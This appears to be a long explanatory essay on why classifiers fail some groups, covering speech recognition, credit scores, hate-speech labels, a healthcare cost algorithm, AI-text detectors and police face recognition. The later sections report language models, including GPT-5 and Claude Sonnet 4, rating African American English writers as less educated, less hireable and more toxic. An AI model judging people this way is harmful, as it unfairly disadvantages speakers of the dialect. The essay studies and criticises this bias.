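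The results for Indian accents also suggest instability, as does a comparison over a longer period. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it had grown again by the latest release.

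They also measured how much performance deteriorated in the cases where a newer system did worse than an older one. In one set, the average deterioration was 11.4 percentage points for Vietnamese-accented English and 3.9 for mainstream American English. The average deterioration was larger for the minority accent in all eight sets, and the difference was significant in six. In the most extreme case, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between a version of Whisper and a later system from Meta.

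These differences are between products from different companies, so they don't directly measure what happens when one developer trains the same system twice. The researchers also selected the accent with the most errors in each set, and error rates can vary more when errors are common. Still, developers seem less likely to notice when a system gets worse for minority accents, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports used recordings chosen with some attention to accents.

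*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that larger systems will eventually solve the problem without special effort, although they still might. Mojarad and Tang studied two regular features of the dialect in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers: the shortening of final consonants, as when "test" becomes "tes'", and the omission of "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but the additional errors associated with each feature did not consistently shrink.

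The missing verb had the larger effect on the transcript of the whole utterance, while the shortened consonant mostly affected the word it was in. This complicates the conclusion from 2020 that the errors came from sound and not grammar. Even then, Koenecke and colleagues noticed that a language model assigned a much lower probability to "he a pastor" than to "he's a pastor", presumably because it had been trained on few sentences without the verb. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English.

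Error rates can be far higher outside English. In *Almieyar* (2026), a test of spoken Arabic dialects, the best system got 34.9% of words wrong. Its error rate by letter was 16.5%, so many of the wrong words must have been nearly right.

### The missing column

A lender can have millions of records of people like Nadia and still be unable to tell which of them will repay. Let Y be 1 if a person repays and 0 otherwise, let X be everything on the form, and let f(X) be the score. The average squared error of the score is then

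E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

where E means an average and Var a variance. The first term measures how much the outcomes differ among people whose forms are identical. The second measures how far the score is from the true repayment rate of people with that form. More rows of data reduce the second term. They can't reduce the first, because it depends only on what the form asks.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical, nearly empty credit records, and 700 of them would repay. Half of the 1,000 belong to a neighbourhood savings club. Of the 500 members, 475 would repay (95%), compared with 225 of the 500 non-members (45%). The application form has no question about savings clubs, so the best possible score for everyone is 70%. The first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a million more records would not change it. Adding a column for club membership would lower it to the average of 0.95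 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, which is about 0.15.

If the lender requires a score of 75%, it refuses all 1,000 applicants, including the 700 who would have repaid. With the extra column, it would accept the 500 club members and lose money on only 25 of them. If it required 60%, it would accept everyone, and the people outside the club would benefit because the lender doesn't know who is a member. Whether a missing feature hurts a good payer depends on whether the group's average is above or below the threshold.

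As with missing examples, the scores cluster around an average, but they can be stable. Two lenders with large, separate samples would both arrive at 70%, and that score would be perfectly calibrated, since 70% of these people do repay. It would pass the usual checks, even though the lender could not use it to predict which of the 1,000 will repay.

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studied the American mortgage market. It combined the credit records of 50 million anonymised people with data on property, lenders and household characteristics to test how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted later default. The score's AUC was between 7% and 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for other applicants.

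To measure this, the researchers had to know whether applicants whom lenders rejected would have defaulted. A rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, so they looked at whether the person fell behind on other debts, such as a car loan. This substitute is reasonable because, among people who did get a mortgage, default on other loans was closely related to default on the mortgage.

The scores could have been less accurate for these groups because a single formula was fitted to everybody, as in the middle band of the earlier loan example. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training a separate model for each group and by giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change meaningfully reduced the gap in accuracy, even with modern machine-learning methods and hundreds of features from the credit records. At least one of these changes should have helped if the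 single formula had been the problem.

Some people have what lenders call a thin file, with few loans or only a few years of history. Differences in the content of the files, including their length, the variety of accounts and any past defaults, explained more of the gap, about half. Most of the rest was among people with no recorded defaults. Some of that may come from differences in how lenders report missed payments, which would be a fault in the labels. Default may also be harder to predict for some groups however much information the lender collects, for instance because it more often follows an unexpected event.

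Blattner and Nelson also modeled lenders' decisions to estimate the consequences. In their model, the random error in the credit score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If the score were equally precise for both groups, the difference in approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it had been inefficient to refuse. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as normally distributed errors, so they are less certain than the measured gap in accuracy.

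Thin credit files can also stay thin, because a person whom lenders refuse builds no repayment history and so looks just as uncertain the next time they apply.

### No category that fits

A classifier normally has to choose from a fixed list of classes. Many programs score each class and scale the scores to add up to 100%, which leaves no way to express that none of the classes applies. If the list is "employee", "unemployed" and "retired", Nadia's scores will add up to 100% across those three. The scores may be fairly even, or one of the wrong classes may score very high. Since no training example shows where a self-employed trader belongs, retraining could easily move her from one class to another.

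The other half of the study by Kunwor and colleagues suggests that adding a missing class after training can be too late. Their cancer model had been trained on 35,346 images to recognise eight kinds of growth. They tested it on 6,517 images of other skin problems, mostly inflammations such as eczema and infections such as ringworm. A model that can only choose between kinds of growth must get these wrong, so they removed its final decision step, kept the list of internal numbers that it computes for each image, and trained a simple new classifier to sort those numbers into seven broad categories of disease.

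The cancer model's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the familiar growths and 0.21 on the new conditions, where guessing would give about 0.14. DermLIP, a model trained on a broad range of skin images and descriptions, reached 0.36 on the new conditions. Even DINOv3, which was trained on ordinary photographs and not on dermatology, reached 0.31. With ten labelled examples of each category, DermLIP rose to 0.41, but the cancer model reached only 0.19.

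The researchers also checked whether images with similar internal numbers tended to show the same kind of disease. In the cancer model, this tendency was strong for growths but barely present for the new conditions, probably because training had discarded whatever distinguishes eczema from ringworm, which none of the model's eight labels required. The models also differed in size and design, so the narrow list of labels may not be the only reason. The comparison between models on the same images is more reliable evidence than the drop from 0.62 to 0.21, which compares two different tasks.

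Categories for people can cause the same problem. A program that sorts faces into "male" and "female" is wrong about every non-binary person, however many photographs it learns from. Its developers may not notice these mistakes, because the test data is usually labeled with the same two categories.

Someone with one Black and one white parent may have to choose a single box on a form. A box for "other" would group her with people who have little in common with her or with each other. Suppose half of the people in that box repay at a rate of 90% and half at a rate of 30%. A classifier given only the box will predict a rate of 60% for everyone in it, which is wrong for both halves.

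Many Indonesians, for example, have only one name, but a form may require both a given name and a family name. The applicant or a clerk then has to repeat the name or invent a filler, and a program that compares the form with a bank record may report a mismatch. The classifier later receives "identity not confirmed" as a fact about the person, even though the form's design caused the mismatch.

A set of categories can cover everybody and still divide some people more finely than others. Critics fault the Fitzpatrick scale for distinguishing more shades of light skin than of dark. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) tested whether the fineness of the divisions matters. Classifiers trained separately on types 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 generally did better than one classifier trained on a balanced mixture. Merging the two lighter groups (types 1–4) could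 make the results worse. If merging lighter types can lose useful information, coarse divisions for darker skin may lose it too.

### Weddings and household objects

Sometimes a classifier has the right category but has learned only one version of it. This is probably why classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse on photos of bridegrooms from India or Pakistan. ImageNet has a "bridegroom" class, but most of the pictures in it showed Western weddings.

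Totals can hide this kind of gap. A collection may have plenty of brides and red dresses, but very few brides in red dresses, which are common at Indian weddings. Ahammed and colleagues counted such combinations in several image collections. In one collection of bird photographs, 53.9% of the possible pairs of a species and a visual attribute never occurred in the training data. Some of those pairs don't occur in nature either, but the researchers found that deliberately removing examples of a pair made a model's internal description of the attribute worse.

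In 2019 DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world. The systems did worse on objects from poorer countries, partly because the same product can look different and partly because it can appear in a different setting. Soap, for example, may be a bar or a bottle with a pump, and a toothbrush is harder to recognise outside a bathroom.

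Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text and need no fixed list of classes, had not solved this problem by 2023. That year, Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 image models and found large differences in performance between regions of the world in all of them, including CLIP, an influential vision-language model from 2021. The strongest models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so these results don't show how well those models recognise a Nepalese kitchen or a Nigerian wedding. But CLIP's results do show that replacing the fixed list with ordinary language is not enough, because a model can accept the word "soap" and still have been trained mostly on pictures of one kind of soap.

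## Failures from error: false labels, misread features and shortcuts

Suppose that people with a record like Nadia's repay 60% of the time, and that the lender accepts anyone who scores above 50%. Suppose also that its clerks wrongly record one in four of the traders' repayments as defaults. The recorded repayment rate for traders like her is then 0.75 × 60% = 45%, so a classifier that accurately reproduces the records will refuse her.

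Collecting more records of this kind makes the refusal more certain. In a sample of 100 such traders, the recorded rate would exceed 50% by chance about 13% of the time, and a lender with such a sample would accept Nadia. With 10,000 traders this would almost never happen. Testing the model won't reveal the mistake either if the same clerks labelled the test data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, make the general point that even a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data or on new data of the same kind, would reproduce a bias in the dataset.

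### Dialect and abuse labels

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts. The training labels often come from paid annotators who know nothing about the person who wrote the post. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated from the wording how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

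Some of the labels came from annotators misunderstanding African American English, in which "his ass" can mean "him". Perspective, a publicly available tool trained on annotators' labels, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% for tweets in the English typical of white users. For the label "abusive" in the larger collection, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. These are errors by the annotators' own standard, so they add to any errors in the labels themselves.

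The way the tweets were chosen probably contributed. The smaller collection came from a search for 1,000 terms in a hate speech database, and 77% of its tweets are labeled "offensive". The classifier trained on it was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Because it raised so many false alarms on African American English but had an error rate of only 5.7%, at most about 12% of the test tweets in that dialect could have lacked the label. A classifier can be highly accurate on such data by flagging nearly everything in the dialect.

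On a separate set of 56 million tweets, both classifiers labelled tweets in African American English "offensive" or "abusive" more than twice as often as tweets in the comparison dialect. Sap and colleagues had no correct labels for these tweets, and they state that they assumed neither dialect is more toxic on average. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, so the problem isn't limited to the two collections Sap and colleagues used.

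Sap and colleagues tested whether context changes the labels by asking new annotators about 1,351 tweets. When annotators had no information about the author, 42.5% of their answers said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when annotators were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about 75% of the annotators were white. The experiment therefore shows that the labels depend on context, but it doesn't show which answers were right.

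Annotators' own views also affect the labels they assign. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

It is less clear how well an annotator's background predicts their labels. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried to predict how individual annotators would label hate speech. A model that learned each annotator's habits separately had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of actual positives found, of 0.608. One that used a combination of education, politics, age, race and other attributes scored 0.725. But most annotators appeared in both the training and the test data, and a detailed enough combination of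 attributes can come close to identifying one person, so the higher-scoring model may partly have learned the habits of individuals.

Cai and Zafarani (2026) used different annotators for training and testing on the main dataset in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, and found a much smaller benefit. Adding background information to models trained for the task changed the AUC by −0.001 to +0.006 on that dataset and by −0.002 to +0.075 on a second, smaller one. Background helped most when the annotators in the training data largely agreed and those in the test data did not. So choosing annotators by demographic category is a rather blunt way to get better labels, although neither study looked at dialect, where fluency is a more relevant qualification than age or income.

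In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak it. Among tweets labeled as not angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often on the dialect tweets as on the others. It also missed joy four times as often on the dialect tweets.

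The fluent annotators found more anger than the outsiders did, but in different tweets. Profanity associated with the dialect influenced the labels of the outsiders and the classifiers more than those of the fluent annotators. The exact rates are uncertain because three people cannot represent all speakers of a dialect, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets had only one fluent annotator.

### How false labels spread

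As Ceccon and colleagues found, false labels do less damage to a group when the classifier can't identify its members. Suppose the lender's form doesn't reveal who is a trader, and traders make up 10% of the people with a record like Nadia's. If the clerks still misrecord a quarter of the traders' repayments, the recorded rate for everybody with this record is 60% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.1) = 58.5%, and the lender accepts her. In general, the recorded rate is

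q(1 − ms)

where q is the true repayment rate, m is the share of the group's positive cases with a false label, and s is the probability that someone with this record belongs to the group. When the form reveals that Nadia is a trader, s is 1 and the rate is 45%.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested this idea on medical images in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They made eleven comparisons, each between two groups defined by age, sex, race or skin type. The AUC for guessing the group from the image ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

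They then relabelled 25% of the diseased cases in one group as healthy. For each comparison, they trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all twenty on the original labels. When the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to identify, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

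However, all six comparisons above 0.9 used chest X-rays, and all five below it used images of skin or the retina, so the kind of image or the size of the collection could explain part of the result. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided most of this problem by using a single collection of about 192,000 mammograms, which their classifier sorted by whether they showed dense or less dense breast tissue. They grouped the images either by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly, or at random, so that a model could not tell the groups apart.

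In one group at a time, the researchers changed the label of 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories from dense to less dense. The table shows how much of the truly dense tissue in that group the classifier still found. They set the threshold using separate validation data, with labels that were either correct or altered in the same way.

| Group with false labels | Share of images | No false labels | False labels in training only | False labels in training and validation |
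|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm scanners | 3% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the validation labels were correct, the classifier's performance on the random third hardly fell, because correctly labelled images that looked the same diluted the false labels. The classifier could recognise Fujifilm images, and it found far less of the dense tissue in them.

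The Hologic result is mostly due to the threshold. Stanley and colleagues set it so that the classifier would flag 10% of the negatives in the validation data. But after the relabelling, about 21% of the Hologic images labelled negative showed dense tissue. Flagging only 10% of these negatives meant raising the threshold until it excluded about half of the mislabelled dense images, along with about half of the correctly labelled ones. The higher threshold also excluded more dense images from the other scanners, and the share flagged fell to 84.4% for Fujifilm and 82.8% for GE. Wrong labels in the dominant group can therefore harm other groups whose own labels are correct.

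### The property wanted and the quantity recorded

A record can be accurate but still a poor guide to what the decision is about, as irregular deposits were for traders like Nadia. Shen, a Harvard undergraduate, called such features differentially expressive in *Differential Expressiveness* (2024). His example is the number of Advanced Placement exams on an American pupil's record. Each exam tests a university-level course taken at school and has a registration fee.

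Suppose two pupils do equally well in five courses, but one registers for all five exams and the other can afford only two. An admissions officer who treats the number of exams as a measure of achievement will rate the poorer pupil the same as a richer one who completed only two courses, even though both records are correct. If poorer pupils typically sit 40% of the exams they are ready for and richer pupils sit all of them, two exams typically represent five completed courses for a poorer pupil and two for a richer one.

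Whether more data would help depends on how the classifier uses a pupil's exam count. If the count is a feature and the label is later university results, a classifier that also receives family income can learn from enough examples that two exams on a poorer pupil's record predict better results than two on a richer pupil's. But if the count is the label for achievement, each additional record reinforces the false conclusion that poorer pupils achieve less.

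A proxy used as the label caused this kind of error in American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, using insurance records but not race.

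The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

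Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including difficulty in reaching a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. A more accurate prediction of cost would still have understated how ill Black patients were, because the costs themselves did.

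In the study's best-known estimate, removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. To calculate this, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. They used the patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available to any program in advance.

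Another experiment better shows what a different label could achieve. The researchers trained new models that differed only in the label they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The hospital would have given up some accuracy about cost, since the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending under the chronic-conditions model, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

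The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may have missed some of their illnesses. But blood tests and blood pressure readings supported the main finding, showing that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and hypertension at the same score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

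### Detectors of AI-written text

Some schools and universities use classifiers to check whether a student's essay was written by AI. Many of these detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each based on the words before it, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The detector estimates whether a machine wrote an essay by measuring its perplexity, which is lower when the words are more predictable to a language model. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity is some evidence that a machine wrote the essay. But people with a small vocabulary also choose common words, so a teacher who relies on the detector may mistake their writing for a machine's.

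*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays: 91 for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-grade pupils. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

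The two sets of essays also differed in topic, purpose and the writers' ages, so language skill may not explain the whole gap. The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average flagging rate fell to 11.77%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the rate rose to 56.65%.

The first of these results is more convincing than the second. ChatGPT had simplified the American essays, so a detector that flagged them was not entirely wrong. But ChatGPT had also rewritten the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those less often than the originals, which were written without AI. A student whose own essay would be wrongly flagged could therefore avoid the accusation by having ChatGPT rewrite it.

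Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT was released. Abstracts by researchers based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even when reviewers had given the papers similar ratings. This suggests the difference is not limited to learners sitting an exam, though the country where someone works is only a rough guide to their native language.

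Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the researchers called their samples small, so their figures don't establish the error rates of current products. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cites further studies that found frequent false accusations against non-native writers. It also warns that these writers' higher scores may reflect subject matter, the conventions of a discipline or individual habits rather than language proficiency.

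After the study by Liang and colleagues, the detection company Turnitin tested its own product and reported that false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts of under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes this test. If the result is right, Turnitin's detector must use more than perplexity, because a longer essay gives a steadier estimate of how predictable someone's writing is but doesn't make the writing less predictable.

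Basu, Zhang and Raheja (*BAID*, 2025) tested four open-source AI-text detectors on more than 200,000 samples that varied by dialect, age, school grade and other characteristics. The main disparity was that the detectors missed more AI-written text in the styles of underrepresented groups. A missed AI essay does not harm an honest student, so this is almost the reverse of the problem from 2023. Together, the tests suggest that the direction and size of the bias depend on the detector and the kind of text.

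A student falsely accused of using AI has little evidence to challenge. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that a plagiarism checker can show the passage a student is suspected of copying, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a probability.

### Identity words and dialect prejudice

In the exam and essay examples, the features had a real connection to the property the classifier was meant to detect, at least in the dominant group. A classifier can also learn a shortcut from a connection that exists only because of how the training examples were collected. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2018 study showing that classifiers can wrongly treat identity words as signs of abuse if those words appear too often in abusive training examples.

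Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 training comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, compared with 10% of other comments. Even if every label is correct, a simple classifier will learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse, and may flag somebody who writes "I'm gay and I live in Leeds". If the developers add 10,000 comments from the same source, about 60% of those with the word will again be abusive, so they need to add harmless comments that contain it instead.

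Large language models learn from varied text, but that text also contains people's prejudices. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models were more likely to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and to convict them of crimes or sentence them to death in hypothetical cases. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed this hidden bias.

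Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, repeated this kind of test between January and March 2026 on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both dialects, with the same content, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

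| Question | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest number, for "professional tone", is perhaps the least worrying, because "no" may be an accurate answer about an informal text if the label just means the style that employers conventionally expect. That reasoning doesn't apply to intelligence, since the content was identical and African American English has its own consistent grammar. Törnberg's texts were few and written for the study, so the changes might be smaller for ordinary writing, which often contains fewer features of the dialect.

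In Törnberg's second experiment, which used names instead of dialect, the result for hiring was reversed. All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable if the name was typical of Black Americans, by an average of 3 percentage points. He suggests that developers have trained their models against discrimination by name, because it is well known and easy to check, and have overlooked dialect. This would fit the results, but he had no access to the companies' training methods. A company that tested a hiring model only by swapping names could conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants, and miss a disadvantage ten times as large for those who write in the dialect.

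In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in different dialects and found more bias when the model received both versions together than when it received each one alone. Naming the dialects increased the bias. Further training to make the model treat both versions the same reduced the average disparity for some traits when it received one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent in direct comparisons. Recruiters often compare candidates directly, so a test on single texts could underestimate dialect bias in hiring.

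These prejudices can also become false labels for other classifiers, because researchers and companies now use language models as annotators. If a developer uses one of these models to label posts for an abuse classifier, the training data may contain the same kind of mistake that Sap and colleagues found in 2019. Switching to another model probably wouldn't help, since 18 of the 19 models rated the dialect as more toxic. Checking a sample against human labels might not help either, because human annotators may misread the dialect in the same way.

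## From a wrong score to a wrongful decision: face recognition and arrests

A wrong score harms a person only if somebody acts on it. Police face searches are an unusually clear example of how this happens, because government laboratories have measured how often the software returns the wrong people, and lawsuits have recorded what officers did next.

### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. The software finds the face, and a neural network turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Police also have a gallery of photographs of people whose names they know, such as everyone they have previously arrested, with a vector for each photograph. The software compares the probe's vector with every vector in the gallery and computes a similarity score for each pair. A common formula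 for two vectors a and b is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, while |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Developers train the network on photographs of many other people until it usually gives a high score to two pictures of the same person and a low score to pictures of two different people.

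The software then ranks the gallery by score and returns the best candidates. Police can ask for a fixed number of candidates, everyone above a threshold, or a combination of the two. Without a threshold, a search always returns somebody, even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. In that case every candidate is wrong, and the first is just the person whose photograph is most similar.

Some systems display the score as a percentage, which is easy to misread. In a lawsuit over one wrongful arrest, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, says in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a score of 93% measures how close two vectors are and does not mean a 93% chance that the pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery, which the police usually don't know.

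### False matches in a large gallery

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of a gallery of one million people will return about 10 false candidates. At 1 in 10,000, it will return about 100.

Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery half the time and that the software always finds him when he is there. Searches then return an average of 0.5 right candidates and 10 wrong ones, so a candidate picked at random from the lists is the culprit about 5% of the time. With 100 wrong candidates, this falls to 0.5%.

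The number of false candidates also depends on who is in the gallery, because false candidates mostly resemble the person in the probe image in sex, age and ethnicity. If 100,000 people in the gallery belong to the culprit's group and falsely match at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the software will return about 10 false candidates from that group. If the police had arrested twice as many people from that group, the same software would return about 20.

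### Why rates differ between groups

Much of the public debate goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. According to Stanford HAI's *The Importance of Being ‘Seen’ By AI* (2019), the three systems had overall accuracies of 88%, 94% and 88%. They were right about white men 99% of the time, but had error rates of up to 35% for women of colour. However, the systems were classifying faces as male or female, so these figures don't measure how often a search would match somebody to the wrong person.

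The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

NIST still publishes such comparisons in *FRTE Demographics*. To measure false matches, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than a young woman and an old man. The test produces a separate rate for each of 50 groups, and NIST lists the ratio between the highest and the lowest.

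Failures to recognise the right person often come from bad photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height for someone very tall, but false matches occur even with excellent photographs. NIST explains that false match rates differ between groups when one group's similarity scores are shifted relative to another's, and that underrepresentation in the training data can cause this shift. When it does, the failure is ignorance-based, because the network has learned too little about what distinguishes people in that group, so their vectors lie too close together.

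A small shift in scores can produce many more false matches. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people in group A follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.727 then gives a false match rate of about 1 in 100,000. If the average in group B is 0.355 and everything else is the same, the rate is about 1 in 10,000. The shift of 0.055 in the average score therefore increases the number of false candidates about tenfold, for example from 10 to 100.

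### The British police test

British police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database contains about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The search software, made by Cognitec, dates from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that several newer versions exist.

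The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an official test of this software. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police photographs, with roughly equal numbers from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity.

When another photograph of the volunteer was in the gallery and there was no threshold, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With pictures this good, the first candidate is almost always the culprit if the gallery has a photograph of him, but without one the software can only return other people.

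The groups differed much more when the volunteer was absent from the gallery. The table shows how many of these searches returned at least one candidate above the threshold. "Asian" mostly means people of South Asian background.

| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
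| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for all Black volunteers and 0.04% for all white ones, a ratio of nearly 140. That ratio is very uncertain, because the white figure seems to come from a single volunteer. At 0.70, the rates were 51.0% and 11.6%. The ratio was only 4.4, but the gap in percentage points was seven times as wide as at 0.80. The rate also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

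A threshold of 0.90 removed all the false positives, but the software found fewer of the people who were in the gallery. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

The Home Office does not give the threshold police use, but says that at this setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are clear. The choice was partly deliberate. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued for using a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

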